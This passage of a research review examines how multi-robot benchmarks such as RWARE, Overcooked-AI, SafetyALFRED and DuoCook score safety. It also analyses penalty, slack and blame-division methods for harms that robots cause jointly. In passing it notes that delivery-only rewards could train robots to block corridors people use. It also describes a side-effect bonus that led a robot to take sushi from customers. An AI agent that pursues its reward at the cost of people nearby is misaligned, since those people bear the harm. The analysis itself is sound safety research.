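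Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the robot's instructions were much longer than the judge's. When the judge received similarly long instructions, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B's recognition score fell from 60.8 to 44.4 per cent, still far above the 12.3 per cent it acted on. The judges also raised many false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with descriptions, had a high recognition score, which required naming the right hazard. But it also reported a hazard in 87 per cent of the scenes where the researchers had planted none, so a robot that acted on every such warning would rarely finish a job.

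Passing the judge's answer to the robot helped most of the nine models the researchers tested. Qwen 3 VL 32B's average score rose from 19.7 to 32.5 per cent, and its score for objects that don't belong in a microwave rose from 0.7 to 71.1 per cent. But it turned off only 43.7 per cent of lit burners, down from 71.2 per cent, so the judge's answer can evidently stop a model from handling a hazard it would have handled alone.

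All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But the test was easier than real work. The researchers rendered the scenes in advance and gave the robot a correct history at every step, so one mistake never led to another. They regard their scores as a best case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with descriptions, completed the task and removed the hazards in only 27 of its 100 runs. In another 16, it completed the task but left a hazard.

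### People and a second robot

SafetyALFRED leaves out people and other robots. Its "multi-agent" version adds only the judge, a second copy of the software that advises the same robot. The hazards are already there when the robot arrives, so the test does not measure harm that the robot itself causes, such as by spilling soup or carrying a knife past someone.

Turning off a lit burner is always right in an empty kitchen, and the scoring assumes so. In a working kitchen, someone may be cooking on the burner, and the fridge may be open because another robot is about to put something in it. If the first robot shuts the fridge, the second has to put down what it is carrying and open it again, perhaps leaving raw chicken on a worktop where a cook prepares salad. This creates a contamination risk even though each robot has followed its safety rule. Testing for such harm requires at least two agents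 that can get in each other's way, like the simulated cooks in Overcooked-AI.

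## Simulated warehouses and kitchens

Researchers often use one of two simplified simulations to train and compare methods for teams of robots that share a warehouse or kitchen. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots fetch shelves, while Overcooked-AI has two cooks making soup. Unlike the lone robot in SafetyALFRED, these robots and cooks can get in one another's way. But the standard score in both simulations counts only deliveries, so a high score is no evidence that a team would be safe around people.

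### The Multi-Robot Warehouse

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) presents RWARE as a test of coordination when rewards are rare. According to *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, a web page by RWARE's makers, the floor is a grid that ranges from 10 by 11 cells in the "tiny" version to 16 by 29 in the "large" one. Shelves stand in blocks two cells wide and eight long, with corridors between them. Each episode lasts 500 steps and involves up to 20 robots.

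At each step, a robot can turn left, turn right, drive forward one cell, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. An empty robot can drive beneath the shelves, but a loaded one must stay in the corridors.

Each robot sees only the 3×3 square of cells around it. It receives 71 numbers. Eight give its own position, heading and load, and whether it is in a corridor. The other 63 are seven for each cell, recording whether a robot is there, which way that robot faces, whether there is a shelf and whether that shelf has been requested. Four robots heading for the same corridor therefore cannot see one another until they are in neighbouring cells. To avoid arriving together, they would need a fixed traffic pattern, such as one-way travel.

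The list normally has as many requested shelves as there are robots. An easy version has twice as many and a hard version half as many. A robot that brings a requested shelf to the workstation earns one point, and the program adds another randomly chosen shelf to the list. The robot must put its shelf back in an empty storage place before it can fetch another, but earns no points for this. The team's score is the sum of all the robots' points.

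A robot that acts at random hardly ever brings the right shelf to the right place, which leaves many methods with too few rewards to learn from. Papoudakis and colleagues trained nine methods in the tiny warehouse with four robots. Five of them averaged about one delivery per episode or fewer. The best, MAPPO, averaged 49, or one delivery per robot every 40 steps.

### Three robots at a crossing

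Suppose robot A is driving north with a requested shelf, and robot C is right behind it. Robot B approaches from the west without a shelf. All three choose to drive forward, which would put A and B in the same crossing cell.

The program never puts two robots in one cell, so it has to cancel either A's move or B's. It chooses the option that keeps the most robots moving. A is blocking C, so the program moves A into the cell, which lets C move too, and B stays where it was. If neither A nor B had been blocking another robot, the program would have picked one arbitrarily.

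At the next step, A drives on, C turns off and B gets through. A reaches the workstation a few steps later and earns its point. B has lost one step, or about 0.025 points at the best team's pace of one delivery every 40 steps. The program deducts nothing else, and it would have done the same if B had also been carrying a shelf.

When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, both stay where they are until one turns away. Papoudakis and colleagues mention that robots can get stuck in the narrow passages, though this rarely happens with only two robots. These blockages, too, only delay the team.

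### Overcooked-AI

Micah Carroll and colleagues adapted the video game Overcooked in 2019 to test how well software cooperates with people, so a person with a keyboard can take the place of either cook. Their original version has five layouts.

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks share a very small room and one pot |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate area and is better placed for different jobs |
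| Coordination Ring | The floor is a narrow ring, so cooks going in opposite directions block each other |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and plates, the other has the pots and the serving counter |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a long counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

In Overcooked-AI's Cramped Room, two cooks share six floor cells. Cook A takes an onion from the left wall and cook B takes one from the right. Both then try to step into the cell between them, the only one that gives access to the pot. The simulator cancels both moves, whereas RWARE would let one robot through. If both cooks keep trying, they will stay where they are until the episode ends.

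If B waits, A can step in, turn to the pot, drop the onion and make room. A soup needs three onions and then cooks for 20 steps. Meanwhile, B can fetch a plate. When the soup is ready, B fills the plate and takes it to the serving counter. The team earns 20 points regardless of which cook did the work.

### What a collision costs

Cancelling a move works like an instant stop that never fails, whereas the example robot in the warehouse aisle needed 1.2 metres to stop. If a robot in RWARE drives at full speed towards a cell that another robot is entering, it loses only a step, so training gives it little incentive to slow down at a crossing or keep its distance.

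RWARE also has no people who could get hurt. In the real warehouses it is modelled on, a person takes the goods from the shelf, but in RWARE the workstation is just a cell, and a delivery counts as soon as a requested shelf arrives. A team of robots that brings shelves twice as fast doubles its score, although in real warehouses a faster pace seems to cause many of the workers' strains and sprains.

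In Overcooked-AI, a person may control the second cook, but only on a screen. If a cook carrying a plate of hot soup walks into the other, none of it spills, so the game leaves out the kind of accident that burned the boy in Pocheon.

The blocked corridor would not affect RWARE's score either. Four loaded robots could fill a corridor from end to end, and if this got their shelves to the workstation sooner, the team would score higher. Since rewards alone shape what the robots learn, training could encourage them to block corridors.

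The domains are this simple partly so that they can be simulated quickly. Papoudakis and colleagues trained some methods for 40 million steps, which is about five years of warehouse work at four seconds a step. Their program can simulate this in about nine hours on one processor core, excluding the time spent on learning. Training in simulation also avoids injuries, because robots that learn by trial and error collide a lot at first.

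Adding a penalty for collisions is easy. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called Spread, in which agents have to cover a set of landmarks and lose points when they collide. But a collision penalty would not help in the corridor, where no robot touches another. Researchers who study joint side effects therefore add their own penalties to these domains.

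### Counting cancelled moves

In May 2026, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, proposed recording how a team works as well as how much it delivers. For RWARE they logged three things that the score leaves out:

- the share of forward moves that the program cancelled
- the share of actions in which a robot chose to do nothing
- how unevenly the robots divided the deliveries

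The measure of unevenness was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the robots' delivery counts divided by their average. It is zero if every robot delivers the same number.

The table compares MAPPO with a related method, IPPO, using averages over five training runs. In both methods, each robot acts on its own observations. During training, MAPPO evaluates the robots' moves using information from the whole team, while in IPPO each robot learns alone.

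| Warehouse | Method | Deliveries per episode | Forward moves cancelled | Actions spent idle | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | MAPPO | 3.4 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.24 |
| Tiny, 2 robots | IPPO | 2.7 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | MAPPO | 4.7 | 2.1% | 6.7% | 0.15 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | IPPO | 18.5 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.29 |
| Small, 4 robots | MAPPO | 0.1 | 0.2% | 19.0% | 0.15 |
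| Small, 4 robots | IPPO | 2.7 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.28 |

In the small warehouse, MAPPO had less than a tenth of IPPO's rate of cancelled moves, but its robots delivered almost nothing. Cardei and colleagues conclude that a low rate can mean either good coordination or hardly any work, so it has to be read together with the deliveries.

The unevenness column has a similar problem, because an episode without any deliveries counts as perfectly even. This probably makes MAPPO look fairer than it was in the small warehouse.

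The 19 per cent average for idleness is also misleading. Its margin of error is plus or minus 53 percentage points, which is about what would result if the robots stood still 95 per cent of the time in one training run and never in the other four. An operator would want to know about a run that bad, which the average does not show.

Even a low rate of cancelled moves can mean many per episode. Four robots together take 2,000 actions in an episode. If half of these are forward moves, IPPO's rate of 2.9 per cent in the tiny warehouse amounts to 29 cancelled moves, or about three for every two deliveries. In a real warehouse, each would be a stop, a near miss or a collision. Some may not involve a second robot, since the definition seems to include a loaded robot trying to drive into a standing shelf.

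These teams also made few deliveries. MAPPO averaged 4.7 in the tiny warehouse with four robots, compared with 49 in the earlier study, although both studies trained it for 40 million steps. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method on this warehouse and reported results from the best point in its training, while Cardei and colleagues used standard settings. The cancelled moves of a badly trained team may be a poor guide to those of a well-trained one, which would have more loaded robots in the corridors but might also have learned to keep them apart.

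### Equal scores, different behaviour

Delivery scores in RWARE differed so much that, in most cases, they were enough to tell which team was better. The clearest examples of equal scores despite different behaviour come from two other domains in the same study.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect items of food, and in the version used here the two agents have to lift every item together. MAPPO and an older method, IQL, both collected nearly everything, with scores of 0.984 and 0.994 out of 1. But 53 per cent of MAPPO's attempts to lift failed, compared with 19 per cent of IQL's. If two real robots failed to lift a heavy load together, they could drop it and injure someone.

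Cardei and colleagues built the other domain, STAT, themselves. Agents choose tasks spread over a floor, and if several choose the same one, the nearest gets it and the rest lose a step. They compared every pair of methods on each version of the floor. The two scores were within 1 per cent of each other in 121 comparisons, but in 31 of those, one method had at least twice as many clashes over tasks as the other.

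They then trained three of the methods again and deducted a point for each agent that lost a clash. Clashes fell by 22, 12 and 4 per cent, while the task score changed by less than 0.4 per cent. The agents could therefore clash less and still do their tasks about as well, but the usual score gave them little incentive to learn this. It is uncertain whether this holds in a warehouse, because agents in STAT cannot block one another's way.

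Cancelled moves are probably the closest thing to a safety metric available in standard RWARE. They indicate how often robots get in each other's way, and an operator could count the equivalent stops on a real site. But counting them would miss the blocked corridor, because the program cancels no moves when loaded robots drive through in a smooth convoy.

### Scores on the older tasks

RWARE still distinguishes well between methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested 11 methods on its hard version, which has half as many requested shelves as robots. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, average scores ranged from 0 to 28 deliveries. MAT-DEC, which uses the same kind of neural network as language models, tied for first with CDS. In the small warehouse, however, MAT-DEC delivered nothing, and HAPPO, which gives each robot a separate policy, did best with 9.7 deliveries.

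The rankings also depend on the set-up. Papoudakis and colleagues found MAPPO clearly ahead of IPPO in the tiny warehouse with four robots, while Cardei and colleagues found the reverse. Chance also affects the results, because each method had only five training runs. The margin around IPPO's 18.5 deliveries runs from about 6 to 31. Differences between methods in RWARE may therefore reflect tuning and chance as much as the methods themselves.

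The Overcooked-AI layouts are less useful for ranking methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the same 11 methods on three of them. In the Cramped Room layout, three methods scored between 280 and 287 points, or about 14 soups, and six scored almost nothing. This layout shows which methods can learn the task, but it hardly separates the best ones. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the best method scored 488 points.

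All the methods failed in the Coordination Ring, where the highest average was 0.13 points. This doesn't prove that the layout is beyond current methods, because the researchers used each method's standard settings and the cooks had to discover a long series of steps before they earned any points. Other researchers often give small rewards along the way, such as for putting an onion in the pot, which makes learning much easier.

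### Newer kitchens

In the original Overcooked-AI, each cook can see the whole kitchen, including the other cook. Overcooked v2 hides part of the kitchen, so a cook may not see the other coming round the counter with a full plate. This is closer to what a real robot faces at a blind corner. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, used both full-view and partial-view kitchens to train cooks with deliberately different habits. Other software agents can then train with these cooks before working with an unfamiliar partner.

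CoGrid makes it easier to run experiments with people. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) used it to rebuild the Cramped Room as a web game. They analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds with a trained software cook, and 18 pairs of people who played together. Two copies of the software cook delivered about 7.5 dishes a round, substantially more than a person and the software cook together. The pairs of people improved steadily over the 20 rounds, while the mixed pairs did not.

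Participants could earn a three-cent bonus for each dish delivered. This gave them the same incentive as the software, and their only reason to keep out of the other cook's way was to save time. A safety experiment could use the same web page but would need a different bonus, such as one that shrinks whenever the two cooks bump into each other.

CoGrid is also much faster than the original program. It can run 1,024 kitchens at once on a graphics processor, for a total of 5.6 million steps a second. McDonald and Gonzalez measured about 3,400 steps a second for the original.

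*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the simple grid with 20 detailed 3D kitchens. A single multimodal language model controls both cooks, using a picture of the kitchen from above to choose what each cook should do next and where. In some kitchens the cooks must share a chopping board or pot. In others, sections of the floor or counter move back and forth, or a barrier forces the cooks to pass food across it.

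The best of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 28 of the 80 orders (35 per cent). A fixed script that was given every object's location completed 21 per cent. The models ran with little time to reason and played each kitchen only once under the main conditions, so 35 per cent may underestimate what the best one can do. Even so, DuoCook leaves far more room for improvement than the Cramped Room.

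Its scoring rewards speed more directly than the original's. A correct dish earns 20 points plus a tip of up to 8, which shrinks as the customer waits. A run of deliveries without an expired order can multiply the tip by up to four. Collisions and spills do not reduce the score.

The models also have few chances to do anything dangerous. The program steers the cooks around obstacles and stops the clock while the model is choosing. It keeps the cooks away from the gaps that open when the floor moves, so they can't fall in.

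## How harm from joint action is modelled

Methods for modelling joint side effects grew out of earlier work on a single robot.

### Preserving future tasks

A designer who penalises side effects one by one has to anticipate each one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general method. The robot earns a reward for its current task and a bonus for the tasks it could still do afterwards. If it breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can no longer put flowers in that vase, so the bonus shrinks.

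To calculate the bonus, the program randomly draws possible future tasks, each of which is to bring the room into a particular state. A task that would take n steps has a value of γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, and an impossible task has a value of zero. The bonus is the average of these values times a weight, which the researchers set as high as they could without stopping the robot from finishing its current job.

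An older method rewards a robot only for being able to return to its starting state. This fails if the job requires an irreversible step. A robot that breaks eggs for an omelette has already lost that reward, so the method gives it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. In one test, a robot had to push a box out of its way. With the older reward, it pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With the future-task bonus, the robot took a slightly longer path that left the box movable.

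The bonus also caused a new problem. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the robot took a dish off the belt before it reached a customer, because the customer would eat it and so end every future task involving it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by comparing the robot's behaviour with a default, such as doing nothing, and giving no credit for saving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The robot then left the sushi alone. Larger problems require a neural network to estimate the bonus, and this made the results less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, the robot still caused about one side effect per round, compared with three without the bonus.

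This method would do little in the blocked corridor, because the bonus covers only what the robot itself can do later. Four robots that leave the corridor after half a minute can still do everything they could do before. Adding the worker's tasks to the list would not be enough either, because no single robot makes the difference. If two loaded robots are enough to block the corridor and four are in it, the other three would still have blocked it if any one had stayed away.

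### Counting the effect on others

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made the rewards of others part of the robot's own. With one other agent acting at the same time, the learning agent's reward for each step is

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂

where r₁ is its own reward and r₂ is an estimate of the other agent's. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

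In one test, two agents in a simulated workshop each had to make a box. The factory needed a key, and there was only one. Each agent lost a point per step. When the learning agent ignored the other, it finished with −24 points and left with the key, so the other agent could not finish and ended with −123.

If the learning agent returns the key, it loses one point and the other agent avoids losing 90. Returning the key is therefore worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011, and the combined score then rises from −147 to −58. This very small amount of consideration removes nearly all the avoidable loss. If α₂ is greater than 1, the learning agent lets the other use the key first. It then loses eight more points and the other loses eight fewer, so the combined score stays the same.

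In a warehouse, the model could account for a worker by using r₂ to represent the time the worker spends waiting. But someone would have to estimate that time and decide how to weigh it against delivery time. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved either problem.

The method also assumes that only one agent learns while the others follow fixed policies, but all the robots in a fleet may be replanning. Suppose again that two loaded robots block the corridor and one does not. If two robots are using it, each calculates that going round would clear it, so both go round. Each then finds the corridor empty, and both come back. If four robots are using it, no robot can clear it by leaving alone, so all four stay. Neither group reaches the sensible arrangement of one robot in the corridor and the others elsewhere.

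Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried an adapted version of the method on two small real robots making deliveries. On average, 46.8 per cent of the states the robots passed through counted as harmful, compared with 40.3 per cent when the robots ignored side effects. They think each robot was less cautious because, with so few robots, the joint penalty was small. This is weak evidence against the original method, because the gap is not much larger than the standard deviation of about five points and because the adapted reward, unlike the original, used the penalty left after subtracting the robot's own share of the blame.

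### One penalty for the whole fleet

At ICRA 2025, a robotics conference in Atlanta, Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented a model designed for joint side effects. It assumes that each robot already knows how to do its own job. Each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, and the fleet's task reward is the sum of the robots' task rewards.

These assumptions make planning much easier. The robot with one shelf in the earlier example had 400 states, so four such robots have 400⁴ combinations of states, or about 26 billion. But if no robot affects another's movements or task reward, the fleet manager can solve four separate problems of 400 states each and get the same result.

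The model then adds a joint penalty, one number that scores the harm done by all the robots together. To define it, Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the features of a state into three kinds:

- local features, such as a robot's position, which belong to that robot
- fixed shared features, which affect every robot but which none can change, such as an ocean current around underwater robots
- changeable shared features, such as the locations and sizes of the shelves that the robots are moving

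The penalty depends only on the changeable shared features. This makes the robots interdependent again, because the harm caused by one robot's large shelf depends on where the others have taken theirs.

Only a central program has access to the penalty function. The robots first plan their deliveries without considering side effects. The program then calculates the joint penalty for the combined plans and, if it exceeds a set tolerance, uses an algorithm called RECON to divide it among the robots. Each robot then plans again, taking its share into account.

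The central program gets the penalty function from its designers or learns it from people's feedback. Either way, the method reduces known harms but does not discover new ones.

The assumption that robots never affect one another's movements is also strong. On a real floor, a robot that stops in a corridor holds up the one behind it. The assumption may be close enough to reality on a wide floor with light traffic. It is least realistic in a corridor too full of robots for a person to get past, where the robots are likely to delay one another too. Rustagi and Saisubramanian plan to relax the assumption in future work.

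An earlier method had several robots coordinate their choices directly by solving a shared optimisation problem. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected it because such problems become intractable for large fleets.

### Lexicographic ordering and slack

In this model, each robot has two goals, to do its task and to keep its share of the penalty low. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use lexicographic ordering, a strict ranking in which a robot pursues a lower goal only as far as the higher one allows. They rank the task first, so a robot chooses the less harmful of two routes only if both are equally good for its delivery.

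On a simulated grid, ties between routes are common. A robot crossing an open square of five by five cells from corner to corner has 70 shortest routes. On a real floor, two routes rarely take exactly the same time, so a strict ranking would almost always leave the robot with one choice.

Slack makes the ranking less rigid. It is the loss on the higher goal that is accepted in order to do better on the lower one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, combined it with lexicographic ordering in a planning method that Rustagi and Saisubramanian also use. If the slack is δ, the robot may choose only from the actions

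A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }, where η = (1 − γ)δ

Here Q₁(s, a) is the total task reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and does its task as well as possible from then on. The robot excludes any action whose Q₁ is more than η below the highest Q₁ in that state, then takes the remaining action with the least expected harm.

Suppose a robot with a large shelf is at a junction. It can deliver in six actions through the corridor or in nine by a detour. As before, each action costs one point and a delivery earns 20. For simplicity, the wheels never slip and the robot cannot turn back. Without discounting, the corridor is worth 20 − 6 = 14 points and the detour 11. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the values are 13.2 and 9.8, so the detour is worth 3.4 points less than the corridor.

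An operator who is willing to lose up to five points might set δ to 5. But η is then 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Since 3.4 is greater than this, the rule removes the detour, and the robot goes through the corridor however much harm it does there. The detour becomes available only when δ reaches about 336, 25 times the value of the whole delivery.

The rule is this strict because it guards against the worst case, in which a robot gives up η at every step forever and the losses add up to η/(1 − γ), which equals the slack δ. A robot that makes a single detour takes its whole loss at one junction, where the rule allows only a hundredth of the slack. Wray and colleagues point out that users can relax the bound in practice.

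Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, avoid the problem by limiting the total loss from the start of the job. With δ = 5, the robot may then take the detour. They warn that plans made with the step-by-step rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan the slack allows.

They also show that the best plan may involve random choice. If the operator accepts a loss of 1.7 points, the robot cannot always take a detour that loses 3.4 points, but it can take the detour on a randomly chosen half of its trips. For a lone robot passing the packing bench, this halves the harm. It helps much less when four robots choose independently and any two can block the corridor, because at least two will choose the corridor 11 times out of 16.

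### Choosing the slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the smallest slack needed to avoid a side effect altogether. The program finds the best plan, removes every action that causes the side effect, and finds the best plan again. The slack is the difference in value between the two plans. For the robot at the junction, it is 3.4 points.

The calculation was made for one robot, and joint harm complicates it because no single action causes the harm. Removing "enter the corridor with a large shelf" for all four robots makes them all go around, which loses 13.4 points in total. Sending only three around loses 10.1 points and leaves one robot alone in the corridor, where it is assumed to do no harm.

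Slack is also a crude limit, because the robot will use all of it for even a small reduction in harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that could give up a quarter of its task reward and cause a penalty of three, or give up half and cause none. A robot allowed to lose half will do so, whether or not anyone thinks avoiding the penalty of three is worth the extra quarter of the reward.

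No amount of slack is enough when every route to the goal does some harm. For these cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the site, which they call environment shaping. Amazon has done something similar to improve its robots' performance, covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air-conditioning units to blow sideways. To keep robots from blocking people's way in a corridor, an operator could open a second passage for people without changing the robots' plans.

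### A penalty that levels off

For their tests, Rustagi and Saisubramanian needed a formula for the joint penalty. They chose one that rises more and more slowly as robots are added. For N robots with large shelves in one corridor, it comes down to

penalty = β log(αN + 1)

where β sets how serious the harm is and α how quickly it builds up. The full formula adds up such terms for each relevant feature. Their reason for the logarithm is that an eleventh robot makes little difference to a corridor that ten already block.

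The table uses natural logarithms with β = 10 and α = 1. The last column shows a variant that counts only the robots after the first.

| Robots in the corridor | Penalty | Added by the last robot | Penalty if the first robot is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |

The eleventh robot would add about 0.9 points to the penalty, as intended. But the first robot adds more than any other, and one robot alone causes exactly half the penalty of three. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a robot acting alone does little or no harm. Changing α or β would not fix the problem, because the curve is always steepest at the start.

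The same tension appears in the test with two real robots, where the penalty applies when one or both are in a marked place. It also appears in the researchers' version of Overcooked, where the side effect comes from carrying ingredients near smelly garbage bins. The researchers want every ingredient kept away from the bins, and one onion beside a bin seems equally unhygienic whether or not a second cook is carrying another. Their underwater test, in which robots carrying chemical samples gather near coral, fits the idea of a joint effect better, because several small traces of chemical may do damage that a single trace would not.

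The shape of the curve can also change which plan looks better. In the earlier example, four robots each need five steps to clear the corridor. If they go one at a time, the corridor holds one robot for 20 steps, and the penalties add up to 139. If they go in a convoy, it holds one, two, three, four, four, three, two and one robots over eight steps, and the penalties add up to 96. The convoy therefore scores better, even though the formula is meant to measure the harm from large shelves filling the corridor together. If the first robot in the corridor adds no penalty, the separate trips score better, with a total of 0 against 64 for the convoy.

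The robots in this model plan separately, so they would not easily form a convoy on purpose. But a designer who compares two fleets by their total penalty could still prefer the wrong one.

### Harms that level off and harms that jump

Some real harms level off as more robots are added. Ten equally loud robots sound only about twice as loud as one. A worker who already has to wait for a corridor to clear may hardly notice another robot in it, unless that robot makes the wait longer.

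Other harms rise suddenly at a threshold. One shelf in a wide corridor leaves room to walk past, but a second one beside it blocks the way. A raised floor that can safely hold ten loaded robots may fail under the eleventh, though a logarithmic penalty would hardly change between ten and eleven. Some harms grow faster as robots are added, because the number of pairs that can get in each other's way rises from one with two robots to three with three robots and six with four.

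A logarithmic penalty still has a practical advantage over one that jumps at a threshold. If two robots are enough to block the corridor and four are in it, a penalty that jumps at two does not change when one robot leaves, so it gives no guidance to a program that adjusts one robot at a time. A smoother penalty falls as each robot leaves. Exempting the first robot from the penalty, or counting pairs of robots, would keep this advantage and also agree with the assumption about lone robots. An operator could choose between such curves by recording how long people wait when one, two or three loaded robots are in a corridor.

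### Whether the task should come first

Ranking deliveries above harm to people sounds wrong, and Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose single-robot method Rustagi and Saisubramanian extend, limit the ranking to side effects that are not safety-critical. They give three reasons for putting the task first. They are interested in settings where the task matters more. Task and harm may also have different units, such as the time it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Finally, a weighted sum of the two takes a lot of tuning and may give no guarantee about how well the robot does its task. They point out that if avoiding the rug made the job take ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt on the rug.

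Only the first of these is a reason to rank the task first, and it is more a choice of subject than an argument. The other two are reasons to rank goals instead of weighing them, and they would support putting harm first just as well. Wray and colleagues introduce lexicographic ordering with the example of a plan that has safety as its main criterion and cost as its secondary one. Their method also allows the order to differ between states.

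*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that under a strict safety-first ranking, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a choice worse than every completely safe one. In the paper's example, a robot gives up a high reward to go the safer way, and considers reward only when both ways are equally safe. This ranking would be absurd if applied to inconvenience in a warehouse, because every trip through the corridor has some chance of delaying someone. The robots would always go round, or not move at all if that was the only way to delay nobody.

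A strict task-first ranking is just as extreme in the other direction, since a robot would save one second of delivery time however long it made workers wait. Rustagi and Saisubramanian found that harm could remain even when every robot in the fleet had updated its plan, because the robots still had to do their tasks optimally. They attribute this to the problem rather than to their algorithm. That is fair, but the ranking is part of how they set up the problem, and an operator who accepted slightly slower deliveries could remove some of that harm.

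A penalty that reduces harm can also make agents less successful at their tasks. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studies software agents rather than robots doing one another favours, reports that a penalty for harming an absent team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. With slack, an operator can at least limit such a loss in advance.

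The blocked corridor can be an inconvenience or a danger. The same four shelves can delay one worker by half a minute or keep another from reaching an exit during a fire, and the penalty formula gives both outcomes the same score. For a corridor that leads to an exit, a limit on the number of loaded robots that the planner may not exceed for any gain in deliveries seems safer than a penalty that has lower priority than the task.

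## Dividing a shared penalty among the robots

A single penalty for the whole fleet gives no robot a reason to change its own route. If four robots with large shelves together incur a penalty of 16.1, each needs its own share of that penalty before it can plan a better trip. Researchers call this division blame assignment, or credit assignment when they divide a reward. In RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors), Rustagi and Saisubramanian base each robot's share on how much lower the penalty could have been if that robot alone had acted differently.

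### From the first plan to the second

In this method, the robots plan their deliveries, the central program scores the combined plans and divides the penalty, and then the robots plan again. This all happens before the robots start work, and they never negotiate with one another.

In the third step, the program works out each robot's responsibility for the joint penalty. It changes one robot's load in a hypothetical situation, keeps everything else the same, and recalculates the penalty. It might, for instance, replace a large shelf with a small one. Rustagi and Saisubramanian call these hypothetical situations counterfactual neighbours. They keep the robot's position fixed because the number of large shelves determines whether people can get through.

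A real robot cannot swap its shelf for a smaller one during a delivery. It can only take another route. Either change has the same effect on the corridor, because both remove one large shelf from it.

### Three robots and a penalty of 11

Two formulas turn these comparisons into shares. Let R be the joint penalty, R\* the highest joint penalty possible, and Rᵢ the lowest joint penalty that robot i could have brought about by changing its own load. The program first calculates

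bᵢ = ½ (R\* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

where ε is a tiny constant, 0.0001 in the tests, that prevents division by zero. It then divides the penalty in proportion to these numbers:

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Suppose three robots are in a corridor. Robots 1 and 2 carry large shelves, and robot 3 carries a small one that adds no penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty with β = 10 and α = 1, two large shelves give R = 10 ln 3 = 11.0. The worst case is three large shelves, so R\* = 10 ln 4 = 13.9.

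If either robot 1 or robot 2 had carried a small shelf, only one large shelf would have remained and the penalty would have been 6.9. Robot 3 could not have lowered the penalty, which would have been 11.0 if it had carried a small shelf or none and 13.9 if it had carried a large one.

| Robot | Shelf | Lowest penalty it could have brought about | Possible reduction | bᵢ | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
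| 1 | Large | 6.9 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Large | 6.9 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | Small | 11.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

The shares add up to 11.0 before rounding. Robot 3 receives 28 per cent of the penalty, although it did not help block the corridor and could not have helped clear it.

### Why the blameless robot pays

The cause is R\*, which the first formula adds to every robot's possible reduction. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include it to keep the values between zero and R\*, because a raw difference could be negative if every alternative open to a robot was worse than what it did. But R\* is 13.9 here and the largest reduction only 4.1, so most of each robot's bᵢ is the same constant. (The factor of ½ has no effect on the shares, since it cancels out in the second formula.)

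The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. Suppose 25 robots are at work and still only two have large shelves in the corridor. If all 25 could be there with large shelves, R\* rises to 32.6. Each of the two then receives 0.49 points and each of the other 23 receives 0.44, so the 23 robots that did not cause the penalty together bear about nine-tenths of it.

This does limited damage because the formula still ranks the robots correctly, with those that could have reduced the penalty most at the top. When a robot chooses between equally fast routes, only the order of their penalties matters, not the size of the difference. Robot 3 may avoid the corridor for no reason, but if delivery strictly comes first, it does so only when another route is just as good. If the operator allows slack, it may also waste time on a useless detour.

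Always counting "no change" among a robot's options would be enough to fix the example. The possible reduction could then never be negative, and R\* would be unnecessary. With ε alone as the constant, the shares become 5.5, 5.5 and almost zero. When no robot could have reduced the penalty alone, the program could still divide it, and the shares would be equal.

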